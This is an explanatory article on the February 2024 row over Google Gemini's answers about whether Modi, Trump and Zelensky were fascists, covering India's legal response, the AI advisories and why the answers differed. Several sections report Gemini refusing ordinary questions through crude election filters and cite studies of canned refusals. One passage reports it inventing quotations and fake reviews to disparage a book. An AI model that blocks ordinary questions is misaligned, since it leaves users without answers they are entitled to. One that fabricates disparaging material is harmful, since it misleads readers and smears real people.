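# Gemini's answers on whether Modi, Trump and Zelensky were fascist (February 2024)

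## What Gemini said about the three leaders, and how the dispute began

In February 2024, a user of X (formerly Twitter) asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Narendra Modi, Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were fascists. Gemini replied that some experts had described the policies of Modi, India's prime minister, as fascist. It did not say the same of Trump, a former US president then campaigning to return to office, or Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. The user posted screenshots, and the next day a minister in Modi's government said the answer about Modi broke Indian law.

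Google launched the chatbot as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini on 8 February 2024, two weeks before the dispute. Its answers come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to many possible next pieces and chooses among them partly at random. Because of this process, which engineers call sampling, the same question can get different answers. On the day the minister spoke, Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy specialist, wrote on X that a model asked whether Modi is a fascist can give one answer now and the opposite answer later, according to Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024).

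A chatbot sometimes shows a stock reply, which is a fixed message, in place of an answer written by the model. An election filter is a rule that detects questions about elections or candidates and returns a stock reply. Such filters can be crude. PRIVACY Forum's *What happens when you ask Google Gemini who is president* (2024), a mailing-list post from that June, reports that when someone asked Gemini who the current president of the United States was, it replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested trying Google Search. Any large language model of the time could have named Joe Biden, so the reply almost certainly came from a filter.

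### The three answers

Storyboard18's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacts to Gemini AI's response to query* included the fullest text of Gemini's answer on Modi, and Scroll.in reported the answers on Trump and Zelensky.

| Leader | Gemini's reply in the screenshots |
|---|---|
| Modi | "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist", on three grounds: the "Hindu nationalist ideology" of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), its "crackdown on dissent" and its "use of violence against religious minorities" |
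| Zelensky | a "complex and highly contested" question with no simple answer, on which the user should "consider various perspectives" |
| Trump | "Elections are a complex topic with fast-changing information"; the user should "try Google Search" |

Gemini's replies about Trump and Zelensky differed, though much of the coverage grouped them together as the two leaders about whom it gave no clear answer. The Zelensky reply addresses the question and reads like a hedge written by the model, of the kind chatbots produce on touchy topics. The Trump reply mentions neither Trump nor fascism and would fit a question about polling hours equally well, so it looks very much like a stock reply.

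Gemini reported an accusation against Modi but did not itself call him a fascist, though a reader of the headlines could easily have thought it did. The Aaj News headline *India hints at action after Google’s Gemini calls Modi a fascist* made that mistake. The Wire, an Indian news site critical of the government, wrote that Gemini "had said yes", then, a little further down, quoted the real wording and called it a statement of fact. Arab News' *‘Fascist Modi’ response by Google’s Gemini AI sparks diplomatic row* (2024) reported that Gemini itself had described the government's policies as fascist, one paragraph before quoting the sentence about "some experts".

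Still, the answer was less neutral than its defenders claimed. It attributed the word "fascist" to experts, but stated the three grounds for it as facts about the BJP, referring to the party's crackdown and its use of violence without the word "alleged". Nover, in *A warning from India*, called the answer "a mere synopsis of expert opinion", but that describes only the first half. The text that Storyboard18 printed names no expert and gives no opposing view. A supporter of Modi could accept that Gemini had only reported an accusation and still object to how it described the evidence.

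### From one post to a minister's reply

The user was Arnab Ray, who writes on X as @greatbong. Indian Startup News (2024) reproduced his post, dated 22 February. Ray told readers above the screenshots to note how Google had trained Gemini "for American non-allies, American allies and Americans", and added "Shame". The post that started the dispute therefore included both the screenshots and Ray's explanation of them, and many people who shared it didn't separate the two.

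A journalist at Firstpost, an Indian news website, then reposted it with a comment that Gemini was "not just woke, it's downright malicious" and that the Government of India should take note. On 23 February, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), replied that the answers violated India's rules for online services and its criminal code. He tagged Google's accounts and his own ministry. According to The Wire, his reply came less than 12 hours after the journalist's appeal. News agencies reported the story the same day.

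Reports written at that speed disagree with each other on several points, and later accounts have copied the errors.

Sources describe Ray's profession differently. Indian Startup News calls him a journalist, as does a South China Morning Post report preserved as AI Incident Database's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* (2024). Arab News calls him an "author and journalist". His publisher's page, Hachette India's *Arnab Ray*, describes a widely read blogger with six books and a doctorate in computer science, who lives in Los Angeles and writes for the Times of India. *He’s Big in India* (Farrell, 2014), a profile in a University of Maryland magazine, reported that he worked as a research scientist in software engineering and called his writing a hobby. He told Farrell that living in the United States let him comment on Indian politics more freely than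 a job at an Indian newspaper would. "Author" fits him better than "journalist", though his newspaper bylines give some basis for the second label.

The confusion may go back to the Press Trust of India, a news agency. Its story, which ran as Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024), said that the minister acted on a complaint from the "verified account of a journalist", and that this journalist had shared the screenshot. This was true enough of the Firstpost journalist, who had reposted it. An editor who then traced the images back to Ray could easily have called Ray a journalist too.

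Sources also disagree about who used the word "malicious". Scroll.in attributes it to the Firstpost journalist. Outlook India's *Govt likely to issue notice to Google over AI platform's malicious response* quotes Ray's post and the "malicious" post one after the other, as the work of two different users. DT Next's *Quickly addressed the issue*, an agency report, also credits a user who was responding to the screenshots. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) attributes the word to the minister, but Chandrasekhar's post, which half a dozen outlets reproduced in the same words, does not contain it. The error matters because malice is a charge about Google's intentions, and the minister's post on 23 February alleged only that the answer broke the law. Editorji's *Govt to send notice to Google over Gemini AI's 'problematic response'* (2024) similarly conflates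 different people's statements when it says that Ray asked the government for strict action, since his post was addressed to Google and made no request of the government.

Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, a longer article on the Indian election, lists the three leaders as Modi, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and leaves out Zelensky. This seems to be a mistake, because every report from the first days that names the third leader in Ray's screenshots names Zelensky. The error may come from Kumar (2024), *Indian Gov to Send Notice to Google Regarding Alleged ‘Illegal’ Response*, an article on the small Indian site IndianYug. It describes the Modi and Trump screenshots and then moves straight on to an answer about Xi from a separate exchange, so someone skimming it could have taken Xi for the third leader. In that answer, Gemini wrote that growing authoritarianism and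 nationalism had led some people to label Xi a fascist, and then spent several sentences on how contested the term is.

### What the screenshots leave out

Outlook India wrote only that Ray had posted what he "claimed" was a difference. There is little reason to think he faked the screenshots, since Google did not dispute them and said within two days that it had worked to address the issue. But three screenshots can't establish much, even if they are genuine.

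The images don't show whether Ray was using the free version of Gemini or the paid one that Google had introduced earlier that month, what settings he had chosen, or where he was. Hachette India places him in Los Angeles, and a company can apply a filter in some countries but not others. A large language model's answer can also depend on earlier messages in the same chat, so a user who has just spent ten minutes discussing Modi's critics may get a different answer from one who has opened a new chat. Nothing suggests that Ray did this, but the images don't rule it out.

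The most serious gap is the number of attempts, because a single screenshot doesn't show how often Gemini gave that answer. If, hypothetically, Gemini gave the harsh answer about Modi one time in five and something milder otherwise, a person who asked five times would have about a two in three chance of seeing the harsh answer at least once, and could post it in good faith as Gemini's answer about Modi.

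Kumar's article, dated 23 February and drawing partly on the Indian Express newspaper, provides a limited same-day check. It describes two further attempts at the Modi question. In the first, Gemini wrote that some critics had accused Modi of being a fascist but that there was no consensus. It set out the critics' case, including his part in the 2002 riots in the state of Gujarat, and then a defence based on economic reforms and welfare programmes. The Trump question got much the same reply as in Ray's screenshot. Kumar does not identify who ran this test. When Kumar asked the Modi question again while writing the article, Gemini declined to answer, replying that it was "only a language model". ChatGPT, OpenAI's rival chatbot, answered the same question with a paragraph for each side and called it a matter of perspective.

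Within about a day, Gemini had given three different responses to the Modi question and nearly the same response twice to the Trump question. This is roughly what one would expect if the model was writing the Modi answers and a filter was supplying the Trump ones. The refusal is harder to interpret, because Google may already have changed something by then. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from a handful of attempts on one small website. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test that week, which was to ask Gemini each question twenty times in fresh conversations and count how often each answer appeared. After Google intervened, nobody outside the company could run that test on the same system.

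### The election and the row over images

The answer was more contentious than it would have been a year earlier because India was eight weeks from a general election in which Modi was seeking a third term. According to the Reuters Institute, voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024, with close to a billion people eligible. The minister, Chandrasekhar, also had a personal stake in the election. By early March, The Wire was describing him as a BJP candidate for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

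Earlier that week, users had posted pictures in which Gemini showed the American Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour. Google conceded that the feature was "missing the mark" and, on 22 February, the date of Ray's post, announced that it would stop generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Critics in the United States were already calling Gemini "woke", and the Firstpost journalist borrowed the word for the dispute in India with the phrase "not just woke". The pictures gave anyone who had seen them a reason to believe that Google had built its politics into the chatbot.

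The following week Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff about the failures. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, reported that the memo leaked to two news outlets and that Google confirmed it was authentic. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable". The Wire quoted the same lines as proof that Google had "buckled" over Modi. Hetzner treats the memo as a response to the images, and the passages quoted in the article mention neither Modi nor India.

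## The Indian government's legal case and Google's response

In his post of 23 February, Chandrasekhar cited "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of India's 2021 rules for online services (the IT Rules) and violations of "several provisions of the Criminal code", none of which he named. Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts* quoted the post alongside a statement that Google emailed on 24 February. "We've worked quickly to address this issue," a spokesperson wrote, adding that Google had built Gemini as a "creativity and productivity tool" and that it "may not always be reliable", especially on current events, political topics and evolving news. In the statement, Google neither admitted breaking the law nor defended what Gemini had written about Modi.

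Chandrasekhar replied on X the same day. "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law," he wrote, as quoted in The Tribune's *AI tool ‘not reliable’: Google; no exemption under law, says Centre*. He called safety and trust a platform's "legal obligation" and objected to companies experimenting on India's "digital nagriks" (citizens) with unreliable models. He expanded on this to the Times of India in early March. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* summarised his complaint that companies were moving AI straight from development to the public without enough testing or safeguards, then apologising when something went wrong.

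Much of this argument would apply to any politician. Google released a product to Indian users shortly before an election, and when one of its political answers caused trouble, Google explained that it could be unreliable on such questions. If that were a defence, it would most help the companies that tested their products least. Whether the argument also works legally depends on the wording of the rule.

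### What Rule 3(1)(b) requires

In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that handles electronic records on behalf of others. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* gives internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples. In 2008 parliament amended the Information Technology Act (IT Act) to give intermediaries a safe harbour, a conditional protection from liability for other people's content. If someone uploads an unlawful video to YouTube, the uploader is liable for it and Google generally isn't.

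Section 79 of the Act contains this protection, which covers only third-party information. To qualify, a service must either only provide access to a communication system, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or choosing or changing its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines the government prescribes.

Rule 3 of MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* defines that due diligence. Under Rule 3(1)(b), an intermediary must tell users its terms and make "reasonable efforts" to keep eleven kinds of information off its service, including obscene material, content harmful to children, impersonation and malware. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to do so loses the protection of section 79 and becomes "liable for punishment under any law for the time being in force". Rule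 7 sets no fine, so a prosecutor would still need to show that the content, or the company's part in it, was an offence under some other law.

Two amendments to the rules bear on the Gemini case. Until October 2022, an intermediary only had to inform users that they must not post the listed material. The ministry then added a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent such posts, so that the obligation would not be "a mere formality", in the words of Vikaspedia's *Government notifies amendments to the Information Technology Rules 2021*. In April 2023 it inserted the words "by itself", which extended the duty to what the company itself publishes. This wording is the best support in the text of the rules for Chandrasekhar's charge.

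But the 2022 amendment also removed "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list. Those were the obvious grounds for a complaint that a chatbot had linked the prime minister to fascism. One remaining ground covers material promoting enmity between religious groups, but only "with the intent to incite violence". Another covers misinformation and patently false or misleading information, but only if someone communicates it "knowingly and intentionally". A third covers threats to public order, which would be hard to show for a private reply to one user. The last covers information that violates any law in force, so a complaint under it would depend on the criminal code.

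The catch-all looks like the government's most promising argument. Defamation was and still is a crime in India, but the law makes an exception for opinions given in good faith about a public servant's conduct. A court would have had to decide whether that exception covered Gemini's attribution of the word "fascist" to "some experts", and whether good faith can apply to software at all. Chandrasekhar never said which offence he had in mind, so it is impossible to say how strong this part of the case was.

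His line about unreliability is right as a general principle, but it doesn't settle every ground of the case. Where the rule requires knowledge and intent, evidence that a model produced a sentence by accident is a real defence. It is a much weaker defence where the rule requires reasonable efforts. Google could point to its quick fix and its existing limits on election questions, but the ministry could reply that Google knew politics was a weak area and released the product anyway. The argument about reasonable efforts is the stronger half of the government's case, though a single bad answer isn't much evidence of a lack of effort without any figure for how often Gemini gave it.

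### The notice and the reported apology

Within a day of Ray's post, officials were discussing a formal notice to Google. The Indian Express quoted a senior official who called the answer on Modi "the trigger" and said Gemini had earlier given another user an objectionable response. Outlook India repeated the remarks.

Chandrasekhar later confirmed to the Times of India that the ministry had sent Google a notice "seeking an explanation on the unsubstantiated results". Lokmat Times' *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (2024) quoted the interview on 4 March. He said Google apologised and replied that the platform was unreliable.

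Headlines reported the apology as fact, as in *‘Sorry’ Google Apologises To India Over Gemini’s Results On PM Modi* (2024), an article on India.com. Yet every version of the story goes back to the minister's interview. None quotes Google's letter or a Google spokesperson, and the company's public statement of 24 February contains no apology. Chandrasekhar may well have described the letter accurately, since companies often apologise to regulators in private for things they don't concede in public. But he was a party to the dispute, and Google could have expressed regret for the trouble without accepting that the answer was false or unlawful. Outsiders can't tell whether the letter went that far without seeing its text.

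### The advisories of March 2024

On the evening of Friday 1 March, a week after Chandrasekhar's first post, the ministry (MeitY) sent platforms a two-page advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It said that anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users must first get the government's explicit permission. Platforms also had to label the output of such models as possibly wrong, prevent "any bias or discrimination" and any threat to the electoral process, and attach permanent identifying data to synthetic media that could be used as misinformation. They had 15 days to report what they had done. The ministry warned that breaking the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution.

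The advisory does not name Gemini, and its opening line presents it as a continuation of a 26 December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. NDTV reported the March advisory as the second in a series. JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models*, a note by an Indian law firm, says the advisory both followed the ministry's strong response to the Gemini row and built on the December document.

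It seems likely that deepfakes led to the series of advisories and that Gemini led to the permission clause. The ministry published no account of its drafting, so this inference rests on wording and timing. The demand for identifying data belongs to the campaign against deepfakes, which was under way before Ray posted anything, and the ministry would probably have issued something further on deepfakes before the election in any case. The permission requirement uses "unreliable" as a legal category. A week earlier, on 24 February, Google had described Gemini in close to the same terms, and Chandrasekhar had used that word in his reply to the company. The demand about bias also matches the complaint against Gemini.

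*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) reports that startups warned the advisory's permission requirement could kill young companies and favour large ones that could afford to comply, while foreign technology firms questioned its purpose. The advisory did not define "unreliable" or explain how to apply for permission. Chandrasekhar then wrote on X that it applied only to large platforms and not to startups. That contradicted the text, which addressed "all intermediaries or platforms", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted doubts about whether a post on a minister's personal account could change an official document.

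Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected more fundamentally that MeitY had no power to issue the advisory. The ministry had cited the IT Act and the IT Rules, but neither section 79 nor Rule 3 provides for licensing a product before its release. The ministry's best reply would be that section 79 requires intermediaries to follow guidelines the government "may prescribe", but in the Act "prescribe" means to make formal rules, and an advisory is a letter. IAPP likewise wrote that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

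On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* and the IAPP compared the two versions.

| | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for "unreliable" models | Compulsory | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry | Due in 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning that output may be wrong | Compulsory | Kept |
| Ban on threatening the electoral process | Included | Kept |
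| Content that AI tools must not help users spread | Anything unlawful under the IT Act and IT Rules | Extended to anything unlawful under other laws |
| Identifying data on synthetic media | Traces the first creator | Extended to anyone who later alters the item |

The ministry had dropped its most controversial demand but broadened some of the others. According to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, the ministry sent the new version to eight large services, including Google because of Gemini. Sarvam AI and Krutrim, two Indian companies building their own language models, did not receive it. So in practice the ministry followed the minister's informal exemption more closely than its own text.

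Gupta's objection remained relevant after the permission clause was gone. On 30 March 2026 the ministry published a draft amendment, MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), that would make compliance with its written advisories part of the due diligence under section 79. Each advisory would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The ministry calls the change "clarificatory". But the rule would seem unnecessary if advisories already bound intermediaries in 2024, so the draft tends to support Gupta. The rule was not yet in force on 22 August 2026, when an official said that the ministry might bring it in separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

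### Whether Gemini is an intermediary at all

Rule 3 binds intermediaries, and Chandrasekhar assumed that Gemini was one. But Google's own model generated the sentence about Modi; nobody had uploaded it for Google to store or pass on. The IT Act separately defines an "originator" as a person who "sends, generates, stores or transmits" an electronic message. The definition expressly excludes intermediaries, so a company can't be both for the same message.

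An Indian court took up the question two years later. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT showed links to rivals' sites but not to IndiaMart's. OpenAI explained that IndiaMart was on a US government list of markets associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMart replied that several of the rivals were on the list too. It also argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and therefore had to comply with Rule 3(1)(n), which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including the right to equality.

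On 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur of the Calcutta High Court refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the case continued. According to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the court reasoned that a search engine points users to existing pages, like a directory, whereas a large language model uses what it has learned to generate new text in reply to a question. ChatGPT was therefore "not a passive conduit", and on a preliminary view it met the definition of an originator. OpenAI had argued for this itself, according to Sourav in *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act*.

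The judge left the question to be decided at trial, after expert evidence. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act* quotes him calling it "complicated and vexed". According to LiveLaw's *No 'Right To Visibility' Exists On Private AI Platforms* (2026), he also acknowledged a competing argument that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user gives it a prompt, so perhaps the user supplies the intent and the company only a tool. Mohapatra, in *Generative AI*, concludes from this argument that the user would be the originator. That is plausible for someone who dictates a false story and asks a chatbot to polish it, but less plausible for Ray, who asked a short question and received an accusation and three grounds for it, none of which he had written.

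If the court's provisional view that OpenAI is not an intermediary holds and applies to Gemini, the charge under Rule 3(1)(b) fails, because that rule binds only intermediaries. SCC Online reports that the court found OpenAI had no obligation under Rule 3(1)(n) for the same reason. But Google would also lose the safe harbour in Section 79, which protects only intermediaries, and as the originator of Gemini's text would have to answer for it much as a newspaper answers for an article. The argument would therefore have been riskier for Google, which faced a minister alleging crimes, than for OpenAI, which faced a company complaining about missing links.

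Being classed as an intermediary might not help Google much either. The rule would then apply, and the penalty for breaking it would be the loss of Section 79 protection. But that protection may never have covered Gemini's own words, because it applies to third-party information, and a sentence composed by Google's model is hard to describe that way. Whether or not a court classed Google as an intermediary, its liability would depend on whether the answer broke some other law, which Chandrasekhar did not specify.

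The government has since become more cautious and no longer treats it as obvious that chatbots count as intermediaries. On 29 July 2026, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, answered a question in the Lok Sabha from Manish Tewari about whether they do. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) quotes his reply that it depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. Tewari had also asked whether the government would write separate guidelines for systems that generate their own content. Outlook India reported that Prasada promised only further consultation and pointed to amended rules, in force since February 2026, that oblige intermediaries to stop users from "creating, generating" unlawful synthetic content. Those rules make sense only if some content-generating tools are intermediaries, so the ministry has not conceded that Gemini isn't one.

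A test based on function also lets the government treat one company differently for different services. Google could be an intermediary when it hosts a video on YouTube and an originator when Gemini answers a question. In September 2026, officials were questioning whether Meta is an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

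No court applied any of this to Gemini's answer about Modi. There is no sign that the government prosecuted or fined Google over it, or that anyone brought a case. In his March 2024 account, Chandrasekhar mentioned only the notice and Google's reply. The Calcutta ruling came more than two years later, and JSA described it as one of the first in India to examine the legal status of a generative AI platform.

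## Why the three answers differed

Ray's post claimed that Google had trained Gemini to treat leaders according to their countries' relations with the United States. Other people who saw the screenshots blamed left-wing bias, Gemini's training text, chance, or a filter on election questions. Several of these explanations can be true at once, because the three answers may have different causes. The Trump reply is easier to explain than the difference between the other two.

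### The Trump reply and the election filter

Gemini's reply to Ray's question about Trump referred to elections, which the question had not mentioned. Two days later, on 24 February, a user asked Gemini for short stories about Joe Biden, Trump, Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, according to a Fox News report carried by DP Tribune (2024). Gemini wrote stories about the other three, but for Trump it returned the same two sentences as in Ray's screenshot, about elections being a complex topic and Google Search having the latest information. A model that picks its words partly at random would be very unlikely to produce identical sentences for a question about fascism and a request for a story. The reply therefore almost certainly came from a filter that reacted to Trump's name, and it does not show what the model itself would have written.

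Google had announced such a filter two months earlier in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023), which DP Tribune dates to 19 December. The company said it would restrict the election questions Bard answered, "beginning early next year", but it gave no exact date and did not reply when Fox asked for one. Ray's screenshot suggests the filter covered Trump by 22 February.

Google published *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) on 12 March, nineteen days after Ray's post. In it, the company's India team wrote that it had "begun to roll out restrictions" on election questions. TechCrunch reported the same day that the limits were already live in the United States and were starting in India.

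Gemini began blocking questions about Modi sooner than that. In *The gaffes and biases of Google Gemini*, a newsletter from the last days of February, Dasgupta found that Gemini now gave the stock "still learning" reply to most of them, including whether Modi had ever answered a question at a press conference in India as prime minister. Dasgupta concluded that Google had given in to political pressure. The timing supports this, as does Google's statement that it had acted quickly. But Google had been planning limits since December, and The Guardian's *Google’s AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) mentions a similar announcement in February for the European elections. The row may have led Google to introduce a planned filter earlier.

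The election filter was crude. Biden was also a candidate, yet Gemini wrote the story about him on 24 February and by the following week was refusing even "Tell me about Joe Biden". TechCrunch found that a typo could be enough to get an answer. In March, 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reported that Gemini would answer "where is Israel?" but not "where is Palestine?". An election filter doesn't obviously explain that difference, and Google had not explained it when 404 Media published.

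In *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, Haman and Školník (2024) measured how often Gemini answered questions related to the European elections that June. They sent it one request a day for 24 days about each of the 27 EU countries. Each request listed a country's parties in the European Parliament and asked Gemini to score them out of ten, both on whether to vote for them and on their effect on society. Gemini answered 139 of the 648 requests, or about one in five, and nearly always gave a stock reply to the rest. It answered 17 times out of 24 about Cyprus, once about Poland, and never about seven other countries.

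It is hard to imagine a political motive for protecting Polish parties but not Cypriot ones. The Cypriot result also means that the same request could be answered one day and refused another, so a difference between two countries on a single day might not reflect any policy. The study's rates don't carry over to February, because it began three months after Ray's post and Google had more reason to block requests for voting advice than a question about ideology. But the study does show that a filter can be very uneven without anyone intending to favor a side.

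In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found a pattern closer to the one Ray complained of. They prompted 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and sorted the refusals into error messages, refusals composed by the model, and canned refusals. They classed a refusal as canned if the same text appeared in reply to different questions. Such repetition is also the best reason to class the Trump reply as canned. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

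Gemini answered questions about Americans less often, at least in a later version that Noels and colleagues set up to imitate the public app. That version's safety filters produced error messages, so they were a different mechanism from the election filter of February 2024. Noels and colleagues also caution that it is often impossible to tell whether a refusal is intentional.

Before the US election of November 2024, Google extended the limits to AI summaries in Search and to image generation, explaining that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* quoted a new stock reply declining to discuss "elections and political figures". That wording would have made much more sense as a reply to Ray's question. In March 2025, Android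 Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among the topics Gemini avoided.

By mid-2026 the general block seems to have gone. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported that Gemini answered election questions in a quick test, though Google's default search still left AI content out of its results for them. In September, Google's announcement *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) said the Gemini app would offer polling locations and live results, and did not mention the old limits. Democracy Works, which supplies the polling data, said in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that this would reach the app "soon". These sources all concern the United States, and it is less clear whether Gemini now answers as freely about Indian politicians.

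### Slant

Without the Trump reply, Ray's three-way pattern rests on two answers, and other answers from the same days don't fit it well. Turkey is a NATO member and so a treaty ally of the United States, yet Gemini told Dasgupta that its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, showed "strong authoritarian tendencies", and gave reasons, while it was refusing to discuss whether Modi did. Xi Jinping leads America's main rival, but the answer about him in Kumar's article was more hedged than the one about Modi. If Google had wanted to protect an American ally, Gemini probably would not have called the question of whether Zelensky was a fascist "complex and highly contested".

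A weaker version of Ray's charge, that Google looked after American candidates first, holds up better. Indians would start voting in April 2024 and Americans not until November, but Google announced limits in a December 2023 post about the US elections and did not publish its Indian announcement until March. On 22 February, a filter apparently covered Trump but not Modi. Google could have done this without any hostility to India, by paying most attention to its home market. However, the December post refers to "the 2024 elections" in general when describing the limits on Bard, so Google may have intended from the start to cover other countries.

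Other critics saw left-wing bias. One X user quoted by Scroll.in called Gemini "preprogrammed as anti Modi" and biased against Hindus. These critics had evidence beyond one answer. Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* reports that in November 2023 a user posted a reply in which Bard called OpIndia, a pro-government website, biased and unreliable, and that Chandrasekhar objected then too. Dasgupta adds that Gemini cited fake reviews and made-up quotations to disparage a Fox News editor's book about political bias in technology companies, and that more than 86% of donations from Alphabet, Google's parent company, went to Democrats in 2020.

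The strongest argument that Gemini's answers were slanted is that the model could have acquired a bias without anyone at Google making a decision about Modi. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and give it standing instructions about tone and sensitive subjects. If the people who write the instructions and rate the answers mostly share an outlook, the model's answers can reflect it even if nobody intended that. The row over Gemini's images had just shown that Google's attempts to correct one bias could produce strange results elsewhere.

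None of this shows that it happened with Modi. Donations are evidence of the donors' politics, and chatbots invent quotations on every subject. The two accusations also conflict, which people tended to overlook. A model with the politics of the American left should have been at least as likely to link Trump to fascism as it was to link Modi, whereas a model that protected Americans should have been less likely to. Gemini's answer about Trump would have helped to distinguish between the two theories, but the filter blocked it.

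### Source text

Paul Paras, a software developer quoted by Scroll.in, wrote on X that the more articles on the internet link Modi with fascism, the more a model will link them. He thought a company could adjust a model's biases on broad topics, but that nobody would bother to give it special instructions about Modi.

The theory that Gemini's answers reflected its training text fits the Modi answer well, because English-language journalism often attributes an accusation to unnamed experts and then gives the grounds for it. The theory also fits the Zelensky answer. Russia justified its 2022 invasion partly by claiming to rid Ukraine of Nazis, and Western coverage mostly repeated that claim to dispute it, so a model trained on both could easily hedge. For Trump, the theory predicts an answer much like the one about Modi, since by 2024 American writers had been arguing for years about whether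 Trump was a fascist. Nobody outside Google could check that prediction, and nobody has published a count of how often the training text connected each leader with the word "fascist".

Even if Paras was right about the cause, Google would still have chosen the text and released the product. Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, told Dasgupta that no data set on political questions is neutral. He worried about American perspectives entering tools used worldwide. Sanjay Kaushik, a risk consultant, put it more bluntly in the South China Morning Post report held by the AI Incident Database, saying that if someone in the US feeds in the wrong data, the answers will reflect it.

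Shivangi Narayan, a researcher interviewed by Scroll.in, said developers can correct skewed data by adding more varied material, but more data won't fix prejudice in how they classify people as "fascist" or "criminal". Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, not from lists of people labelled fascist, so her concern about classification applies more to later training and to filters. Suchit Ahuja, an academic cited in the South China Morning Post, took Modi's 77% approval rating as a sign that something was wrong with Gemini's training, but Gemini's answer was about what experts had said, and experts can criticize a popular leader.

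### Chance and the choice of screenshots

Kumar's article gives some support to Prakash's point about sampling, since the replies about Modi changed within about a day. Anil Bandhakavi, an AI director at the fact-checking company Logically, told Scroll.in that the variety is deliberate and imitates the way people talk.

Some made-up numbers show how far chance alone could go. Suppose Gemini treated all three leaders identically, with a one-in-two chance each time of giving the "some experts" answer and the same chance of giving a milder one. Someone who asked once about each leader would get three matching answers only one time in four:

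(1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4

The answers would differ three times in four, even though the model was not biased for or against any of the three leaders. One time in eight, Modi alone would get the harsh answer.

Repeating the question would help distinguish bias from chance. Suppose someone asked about each leader 20 times in fresh chats, and an unbiased Gemini was equally likely to answer harshly or mildly each time. It would give any given leader 18 or more harsh answers only about 2 times in 10,000 (211 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 answers). If Modi got 18 harsh answers and Zelensky 9, chance would be a very poor explanation.

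Sampling can explain a difference between single screenshots, but not a stable difference in rates. The random choice follows probabilities that the model has learned. If Gemini gave the harsh answer about Modi nine times in ten and about Zelensky one time in ten, each answer would still depend on chance, but the gap between the leaders would come from training. Prakash was right that one answer proves little about Gemini, but that doesn't settle whether the probabilities were fair.

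The way screenshots spread makes chance a stronger explanation than it first seems. If 1,000 people had asked the even-handed Gemini in the example the three questions, about 125 would have seen it single out Modi. Those people would have been far more likely to post their results than people who got three matching answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, and Ray may well have asked each question once. Many users were also looking for Gemini's mistakes that week.

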